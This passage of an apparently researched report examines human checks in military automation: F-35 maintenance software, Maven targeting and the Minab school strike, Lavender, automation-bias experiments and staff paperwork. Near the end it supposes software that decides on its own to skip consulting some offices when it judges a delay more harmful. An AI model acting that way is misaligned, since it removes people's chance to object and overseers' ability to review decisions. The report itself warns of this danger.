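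Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining service life. Under F-35 policy, a jet must be electronically "complete" in ALIS before it can fly, meaning that ALIS holds a record for every installed part that needs one. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground, even when the mechanics know the part is safe and correctly fitted.

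For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five of the ten US F-35 sites, and users at all five said such errors were frequent. One site had up to 400 problems with records in a week. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 came without their electronic records.

Squadron leaders can overrule ALIS when it does not clear a jet to fly, and people at one site told GAO that leaders there commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 bad records. How often leaders did this varied by site and type of part. One commander generally made maintainers correct the data first, but said that in a war his squadron would fly without the corrections. Leaders often had good reason to overrule the software, but some users worried that squadrons that kept ignoring false alerts would one day ignore a real one. The mechanic with 49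 false gearbox alerts would face the same danger.

Maintainers kept their own spreadsheets because they did not trust the data. One site estimated that keeping them took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, about the full-time work of three to five people. An Air Force site had 20 people working full-time to track ALIS problems and press the contractor to solve them. At another site, jets were grounded for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of their possible flying hours, while the unit waited for the contractor to resolve ALIS-related problems. These figures come from single sites and may not be typical. At the time, the Pentagon did not know how ALIS affected the fleet as a whole.

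ALIS was supposed to reduce the number of people needed to support the jet, but users at four of the five sites said it required more people than planned. The extra staff mostly tracked down data and gained no new authority to refuse a flight.

ALIS can also make the jets look more reliable than they are. Pilots sometimes have to restart an F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all. Missing records can therefore hide faults in jets that are still flying, and they can also keep a sound jet on the ground.

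### ALIS becomes ODIN

In 2020 the F-35 programme office announced that the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) would replace ALIS. It later paused the new software for lack of money, according to Air Force Times' *F-35 program office announces a ‘strategic pause’ on new logistics system*. At the time, the Air Force expected squadrons to receive the software between 2023 and early 2025, according to its budget documents, but Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported that the first deliveries had been delayed until 2025.

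The work continued in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order for more of it, due to finish by December. Squadrons can take ODIN's computers abroad much more easily because they fit into two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server could weigh more than 800. But the new computers also run ALIS software, so old faults may remain.

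In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO evidence that it now measures how ODIN affects the fleet, and GAO closed the last of its 2020 recommendations. This is progress, since the Pentagon could not do it in 2020, but it does not show that the part records are now accurate. If they are not, sound jets will be grounded just as often, even with faster computers.

### The Army's maintenance assistant

The US Army is trying a less ambitious use of AI. Its Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance program, which was being piloted in October 2026, answers soldiers' questions about repairs by drawing on technical manuals, with 200 to 250 included so far. Soldiers also use it to record faults, which their supervisors vet before deciding what level of repair is needed. Supply clerks use it to check which parts are in stock. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*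 (Lawrence, 2026) reports that about 4,000 users have given feedback.

Early versions of the program often made up answers. The developers reduced this by having the AI quote the relevant passage from a manual instead of composing its own answer. A soldier can check a quoted passage, which matters because an invented answer may sound just as convincing. If the program can't help, the soldier can reach a civilian expert by video or chat, which brings another person into the repair.

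The supervisor is still a checkpoint, but sees an entry that the program has helped to write. If the AI quotes a correct passage about the wrong model of radio, the soldier may follow it and the supervisor may approve the result, particularly if both are prone to automation bias. Supervisors who still know the equipment are the best protection against this. The program does not yet predict failures, though that is a goal. Once it does, the Army will need someone to set the alert threshold and decide whether a supervisor may close an alert without replacing the part.

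### Suppliers who can ground a fleet

F-35 squadrons cannot always decide for themselves whether a jet is fit to fly. In 2020 the jets' maintenance data passed from each squadron's server to a national server, and then to a single central unit that Lockheed Martin owned. When a record was wrong, the squadron filed a request and waited, sometimes for months. A manufacturer that controls data, updates or parts is thus another checkpoint, which few people chose deliberately. *Allvin* (Losey, 2025) reports that Air Force officials regret not buying the rights to the F-35's technical data, because the lack of those rights has slowed repairs. They have promised not to repeat the mistake with the F-47, their next fighter.

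Late software can unintentionally ground aircraft. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with a new set of computers, and according to DOT&E, none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021, but only 44% of the time in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest drop to the jets with the new computers, scarce parts and corrosion. The military's own mechanics cannot repair some of the corrosion without the contractor because they lack the technical data.

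The Pentagon also has trouble keeping track of its parts, many of which contractors hold. *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a GAO report from November 2026 on a stock of about 26 million parts worth $31 billion. More than 17,000 of these parts, worth at least $1.3 billion (about 4% of the total value), were unaccounted for.

The US government is trying to take back some control. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 programme, told senators in June 2026 that new logistics software would "enhance government control" (Masiello, 2026, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*). The government is writing its own software for ODIN for the same reason.

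Allies depend on the United States as well as on Lockheed Martin. They share a pool of spare parts, and they own more than 65% of the F-35s stationed in Europe and the Pacific. The US government suspended Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, which shows that a supplying state can cut off a customer openly. *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (Insinna, 2019) reports, based on US documents, that two partner countries threatened to leave because of problems with the programme.

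Some people suspect that the United States could disable an ally's F-35s at once. The Turkish news article *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin* (Makas, 2026) describes allies' worries about an "emergency button". There is no public proof that such a switch exists, but allies' dependence on the United States for parts and updates is documented, and an air force cut off from them would probably lose the use of its jets gradually. It is unclear how quickly, because by December 2019 the Pentagon had not worked out how long an F-35 could safely fly without a connection to ALIS. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States stopped supporting them, partly by stripping parts from others, but the F-14 depended far less on software.

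Suppliers can limit some equipment remotely, even during a war, and AI companies may do the same with their models. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals for Starshield, a military satellite network run by SpaceX, no longer worked above about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said that the US military and ultimately the president decide on such limits, but accounts differ on who ordered this one. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a newsletter article, compares the case with the F-35 but does not argue that the jet has a literal kill switch, and the Starshield limit is not evidence about what is inside the jet.

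A supplying state could use this power to stop an ally from starting a reckless war, or to leave an ally defenceless during an invasion. The state has much more freedom than a mechanic, who can ground only one aircraft at a time and must name a fault in it.

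## Intelligence processing and target selection

Intelligence analysts help select targets for aircraft, and they are among the few support workers who see enough to tell whether an order is wrong. But armed forces have a strong reason to automate analysts' work, because sensors collect much more than people can look at, and analysts cannot catch mistakes in images they have no time to open. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

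### From sensor data to an approved target

Suppose a drone films four vehicles beside a warehouse. The video goes into Maven, the Palantir platform, along with many other feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, draws a yellow box around each vehicle and labels it, perhaps as a missile launcher. An analyst, who used to find such vehicles by watching the video, now confirms or rejects the label.

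The next step, fusion, combines everything known about the same object. Maven puts radar tracks, intercepted signals and satellite images on one map, and language models summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

Someone then nominates the vehicles as a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Maven also compares the aircraft and missiles that could make the strike by distance, fuel and time. In the war with Iran, it also proposed attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Lawyers and targeting specialists still check the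 strike's legality and the expected harm to civilians. If a commander approves, a user can order the strike from the same screen.

| Step | What Maven automates | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Brings the feeds together | Decide where to point the sensors |
| Detection | Finds and labels objects | Confirm or reject the labels |
| Fusion | Puts all sources on one map, summarises documents | Judge what a place is used for |
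| Nomination | Suggests targets, ranks the available weapons | Choose what to propose |
| Legal and civilian-harm check | Passes the request along | Judge whether the strike is lawful and what harm it would do |
| Approval | Carries the request up and the order down | Approve or reject |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Eliminating those transfers removes the risk of someone copying a coordinate wrongly, but also the chance for someone to notice that something does not fit.

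The value of the remaining human check depends on how it is done. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. The software has improved greatly since, but the old figures can serve as an illustration. If Maven labels 100 objects as launchers and 60 of them really are, a reviewer who judges each object independently and is right 84% of the time will pass about 50 real launchers and 6 false ones, so 89% of what goes forward is correct. A reviewer who does this for half the labels and accepts the rest unseen is still a human in the loop, but will pass about 55 real launchers and 23 false ones, so only 70% is correct.

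### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) is the source of the best-known figure for how many people Maven can replace. It compares about 20 people using Maven with the more than 2,000 in the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 for a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The corps was measuring itself against a high standard, since many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US history.

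Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, and the comparison does not include error rates or counts of civilians harmed. In an exercise, the organisers know which targets are real, and no civilians live near them. The count of 20 people also excludes the engineers at the at least 21 companies whose software they depended on.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's original figure was a reduction in people. Neither version shows that 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000, though some of the 2,000 presumably spent their days moving data and had little chance to catch any.

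Army leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested Maven much harder than any exercise had. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. In a sworn declaration, Stanley put the total at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Schogol (2026) confirmed in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the declaration is authentic. In September, at the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. By then, Maven had roughly twice as many users as in January.

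These totals measure how many targets there were to review, not how many the software found. Many were fixed sites that analysts had listed years earlier, and Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 342 a day, and the person-hours needed to review them equal the number of targets times the minutes spent on each, divided by 60.

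| Time spent on each target | Average day (342 targets) | First day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86 person-hours | 250 person-hours |
| 2 minutes | 11 person-hours | 33 person-hours |

On an average day, nine people working slightly under ten hours each could spend 15 minutes on every target, so even a cell of 20 need not rush its checks for lack of reviewers. On the first day, the same check would have needed 25 people doing nothing else. The commander's time is a tighter limit. A single commander who approved all 342 of an average day's targets in 12 hours would have about two minutes for each, and on the first day 43 seconds. Commanders can delegate approvals, and much of the review of planned targets takes place before a war, but that review may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

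### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault.

The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but a US military database still listed it as part of the base. The Decoder reports that an American analyst had flagged the site in 2019, but the note was in a system that was not linked to the targeting database. This human check had no effect because nobody who approved the strike saw the analyst's note.

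Military lawyers also examine the target list, and reviewers normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. The platform staff used to prepare the targets displayed alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

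If that is right, the software gave a warning and people overrode it. A warning that users can dismiss is not a checkpoint, because the operation can go ahead without anyone resolving the problem it flagged. The system would have had a checkpoint if it had blocked the release of any target with old data until an analyst had looked at a recent image. That would also have slowed the opening strikes, when a delay can give an enemy time to move or fire its missiles.

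People disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March 2026, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who built and maintained the target list. They thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review had named overreliance on AI, old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline goes further than the findings. Both accounts can be true, since analysts may have left a wrong entry in a database and others may then have trusted a fast system that relied on it.

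Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that critics should name the particular system they mean, because different kinds of system have different faults. Here the central failure was an outdated record. A better computer-vision model would not have helped unless someone had used it to check that record. More analysts might have helped, but the Pentagon had lost some of the relevant people for reasons unrelated to automation. Secretary Hegseth had sharply cut back an office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians.

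The Pentagon has published no findings that would settle the matter. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. More than 120 days later, the military had released nothing. Cohen reports that an investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. Its leaders had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the evidence. A year earlier, such a review had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director was later fired. A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that the separate investigation replaced the review. Maven's records of who dismissed which warning can do little to prevent another mistake while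 so few people are allowed to read them.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. It cannot correct the official database, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it. This protects the database from software errors, but the next warning will again need someone to act on it.

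### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Reports from Gaza describe a much less thorough check than the one planned at Central Command. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people.

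Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 person-hours. At 15 minutes each, it would take 9,250 person-hours, or roughly 23 people working ten hours a day for 40 days. An army of Israel's size could have assigned that many reviewers, so if the reports are right, it chose to keep the reviews short.

The Israeli military disputes the reports. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the account of decisions made in seconds is probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

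That explanation shifts attention from the reviewer to whoever sets the threshold, who has the same kind of power as the officer who sets the alert level for helicopter gearboxes. Lowering the threshold adds names to the list, and more of them will be wrong, even if officers spend as long on each review as before. The explanation does not show how carefully officers reviewed the names. Logs of the time they spent on each name could help show this, but the public evidence is mainly anonymous testimony and official denials.

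### Petrov, Perroots and the Vincennes

The strongest examples of people correcting machine errors and alarming intelligence reports come from 1983. On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not yet be sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

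Petrov did not have the power to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But he had an idea of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the warning system lacked. He was an engineer, and later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. His background therefore mattered, as well as the presence of a person at the desk.

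In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on unusual alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. An official American review in 1990 found that the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterwards. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to war, but the case gives reason to doubt that a fuller picture, of the kind Maven now assembles, always leads to a calmer decision.

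People have also made things worse. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a slightly narrower claim, that the system recorded a climbing plane sending a civilian identification code while crew members reported a descending plane sending a military one. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the captain had to rely on what others called out.

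*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which Patriot air defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles or planes. Army practice favoured leaving the system on its automatic settings, and this trust in the machine led to three deaths.

The Patriot accidents involved automation bias. The Vincennes case is closer to the opposite error, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. These cases are famous because of how they ended. Petrov looked wise for dismissing a false warning, but the same reasoning would have looked reckless if the warning had been true. A handful of such cases therefore cannot show which error is more common.

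### Testing automation bias on 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn measured these errors in about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

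In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right or wrong. These eight combinations, plus a control condition without advice, made nine conditions.

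People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How likely they were to switch after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

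Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The best performers also paid attention to the adviser's record, following the well-tested AI in about 20% of rounds and the untested one in 16%. This is some evidence for keeping staff who can still do the job by hand, because people who know they are good at a task are less likely to defer to the AI.

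The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so the rate of switching alone does not measure bias. Few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so there is little data for the upper end of the curve. The participants were also members of the public, not trained analysts who do this kind of work every day.

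### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

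| | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted error rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The switching rates in the table come from the paper's summary statistics. Its text gives rates about half as large, 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, but in both sets of figures cadets switched roughly 40% less often. Cadets also responded more to evidence of the adviser's quality. According to the text, they switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

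The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row is more useful for judging how well a human check works, because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. By this measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice about one time in twelve, and civilians nearly one time in five. The estimate for cadets is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%, because it is based on only about 20 mistakes.

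Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that the cadets' training had not reduced it. The aversion figures are probably too high. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, as the random assignment implies, participants did not follow about 90% of the correct advice. Many of them had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds is close to the total that all participants would have had with AI advice. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the AI.

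The comparison between the groups has other limits. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The cadets took part three years later and came from a single course, where 45% of those invited volunteered. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, so it is hard to say how much their training in AI contributed. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a reviewer may never question a building because the software has not flagged it.

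Real targeting may produce more automation bias than these experiments did. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a Maven user usually sees the yellow box first. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that a person in this position keeps the authority to decide but chooses among options that the system has already ranked and filtered. The advice in the experiments was also wrong at random, whereas a useful system is right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but people can find the remaining ones harder to catch.

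On the other hand, an analyst with 15 minutes and several kinds of imagery should do better than a student with ten seconds and one picture. If 1% of 13,000 recommended targets were wrong, there would be 130 bad recommendations. Reviewers who erred at the cadets' rate would let about 11 through, and at the civilians' rate about 24. No armed force has published its own reviewers' error rate, but armed forces could measure it by mixing known false targets into the queue, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans.

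## Headquarters staff, legal review and administration

Before anyone fuels an aircraft or moves a battalion, headquarters staff have to turn what a commander wants into an order others can follow, mostly by writing documents and passing them between offices. The documents slow operations down, but they also record who agreed to what.

### From an intention to an order

Suppose a US general wants to send a battalion of 700 soldiers to a port near a disputed border within ten days. Each section of the general's staff keeps a running estimate, an up-to-date judgment of what its field allows. The intelligence section estimates how the neighbouring country will react, and the logistics section works out that the port can supply the battalion for only five days. Planners combine the estimates into several courses of action, or ways of doing the job, and the general chooses one.

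A judge advocate then gives an opinion on whether the plan is lawful, for example whether the host country has agreed to it. A finance officer checks that Congress has provided money for this purpose. The draft order goes to the offices it affects, and an office that objects can usually force someone more senior to settle the matter. Once the general signs the order, an official decides its classification level and a clerk files it.

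Several of these steps require someone to attach their name to a decision. US officials who certify an improper payment may have to repay it themselves, which gives finance staff an unusually strong reason to ask questions. Under a 2009 executive order, officials who classify information must identify themselves on the document and give a reason. A court, an inspector or a congressional committee can use a signature to identify whom to question, whereas people who go along with a spoken order may leave no trace. The officials who withheld their signatures from Kapp in 1920 understood that signing would leave evidence of their involvement.

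Much of the delay in staff work protects nobody. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) describes a task that reached his desk at the Pentagon weeks overdue. It had gone to the wrong office several times and sat for days each time without anyone giving it useful thought.

### Budget officials and the aid to Ukraine, 2019

For fiscal year 2019, Congress gave the Pentagon $250 million for security aid to Ukraine. In July 2019 Mark Sandy, a career official at the White House budget office, learned that President Trump wanted to hold the money back. Extracts from Sandy's testimony published by the House Intelligence Committee (2019) show that he immediately asked whether doing so would violate the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. According to Lawfare, Sandy told Michael Duffey, a political appointee, that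 they would have to consult the office's lawyers first.

The budget office releases money to departments through apportionments, legally binding documents to which it can attach conditions. Sandy signed the first hold on 25 July, after consulting the lawyers. It was a footnote describing a "brief pause" that would not stop the Pentagon from spending the money in time. Duffey then took over Sandy's responsibility for clearing the aid, Courthouse News reports. In a memo on 7 August, Sandy and other staff recommended that Duffey release the money because the hold undermined national security, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. A lawyer in the office disagreed with the hold on legal grounds, and a colleague left in September after expressing frustration about it (Roll Call's *Transcript highlights Ukraine concerns among career OMB staff* (2019)).

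GAO's *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance* (2020) lists nine footnotes that the budget office used to withhold about $214 million for seven weeks. From 20 August, the footnotes omitted the earlier assurance that the Pentagon would have time to spend the money. Elaine McCusker, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, had been warning the budget office by email that time was running out, but the hold continued until Trump released the aid on 11 September. Two days earlier, the intelligence committees had learned that a whistleblower had filed a complaint about his dealings with Ukraine.

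The officials' objections therefore stopped very little, because Duffey could sign the documents himself. But because a document was required, the budget office had to give a reason. It wrote that it was holding the money "to determine the best use of such funds", and GAO ruled in January 2020 that this was a policy reason, which the law does not allow. GAO made its ruling even though the Pentagon had not answered several requests for information.

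GAO later examined a separate hold on State Department aid to Ukraine and found it lawful, because Congress had given the president more discretion over that programme (Government Executive (2022)). An official who refused to process both holds would have rejected a lawful one along with the unlawful one.

### Army staff and the missiles for Iran, 1986

In 1985 and 1986 President Reagan's administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. Some of Reagan's aides sent part of the proceeds to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels for whom Congress had cut off military aid.

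In June 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called a draft policy that included military equipment for Iran "almost too absurd to comment on". *Officers of the Department of Defense*, part of independent counsel Lawrence Walsh's final report on the Iran-Contra affair, quotes his note. Arms-sales experts at the Pentagon later warned in a memo that the shipments were politically unwise and that the government would have to notify Congress. Weinberger's military assistant, Colin Powell, passed the memo on, but Weinberger said he did not recall receiving it (Los Angeles Times' *Gen. Powell Escapes Criticism*).

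In January 1986 the CIA asked the Pentagon for 4,000 TOW anti-tank missiles, and the request went down the Army's chain of command. According to *Behind Colin Powell's Legend* (2000), a Consortium News article hostile to Powell, the Army chief of staff, John Wickham, insisted on a memo raising the duty to notify Congress. A general took the memo to Powell on 7 March. Five days later Powell handed it to John Poindexter, the national security adviser, who put it in a White House safe. The law required "timely" notice without defining the word. Poindexter planned to notify Congress on the last day of Reagan's presidency, almost three years later.

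The Pentagon transferred 2,008 TOW missiles and 3,976 spare parts for Hawk anti-aircraft missiles to the CIA, according to *Department of Defense's Transfer of Arms to the Central Intelligence Agency* (1987). That is about half the number of TOWs the CIA first requested, but there is no sign that the memo caused the reduction. Army leaders had pointed out the legal duty in writing and could then regard it as someone else's responsibility. The sales became public only when a Lebanese magazine reported them in November 1986.

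Records mattered more afterwards. Poindexter and Oliver North, the aide who ran much of the operation, deleted thousands of messages from the White House email system, but investigators recovered copies from backup tapes. Weinberger's notes, which he had not given to investigators, led to criminal charges against him in 1992. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him before the trial.

### What AI drafts and what people still see

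GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main tool for automating paperwork, had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). More than 2 million people used it in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Staff have built more than half a million custom agents on it, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google sponsored that page, and staff used its software to build the agents. The number of agents does not show how many people still use them.

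| Work | Does a person still decide? | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, reports and briefings | Yes, whoever signs or sends them | A finished draft, and the sources only if the person opens them |
| Tasks given to custom agents | Depends on how the builder set up the agent | Anything from each step to the result alone |
| Military plans | Yes, the commander | A short list of options |
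| Legal reviews | Yes, the lawyer who signs | A draft that already contains a conclusion |
| Classification (pilot) | Not yet clear | Probably a proposed level of secrecy |

Officials boasted of using AI to write reports for Congress. Congress often demands a report to make someone in the Pentagon look into a question. If an official signs an AI draft without checking it, Congress gets its document but nobody has looked into the question. But many of these reports are routine, and staff who finish them sooner can spend more time on the few that matter.

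AI is already fast at planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced courses of action in under a minute. Evaluators rated 97% of its solutions viable, meaning they could work with the fuel and forces available. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their solutions were viable. The software benefited from data that its maker had cleaned up beforehand, and one operator called its output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

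At those rates, someone who checks 100 plans will find about 52 bad ones if people wrote them and 3 if the software did. The software's plans are better by this measure, though its rarer mistakes may be harder to catch, as with targeting software. A viable plan can also be unwise or unlawful. As an essay in War on the Rocks argues, more analysis cannot settle which risks are acceptable or which goals should come first, and faster planning may leave commanders less time to think about either.

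Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders target options within seconds. People still select the targets. Tucker (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. It is unclear how much headquarters use Agent Network. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

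Much less is public about legal reviews. Military lawyers can use GenAI.mil like other staff, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many opinions AI helps to write. A model can find relevant rules quickly, which could help a lawyer who has 20 minutes to review a plan. But an officer who wants a favourable opinion could reword the facts until the model produces one, then send the lawyer only that draft, so that the lawyer starts from a conclusion the officer has influenced.

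Canter writes that software could also decide which offices to consult. A program that knew an agency's priorities might conclude that a late decision would do more harm than an incomplete review, and leave some offices out. He thinks this would sometimes be right, but warns that it is politically dangerous and could make everyone think alike. He would leave such choices to older kinds of software that follow rules written by people, so that someone can trace the reason for them. Even so, an office that is left out cannot object to the draft, and may not learn of it until the order has gone out.

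### The classification pilot

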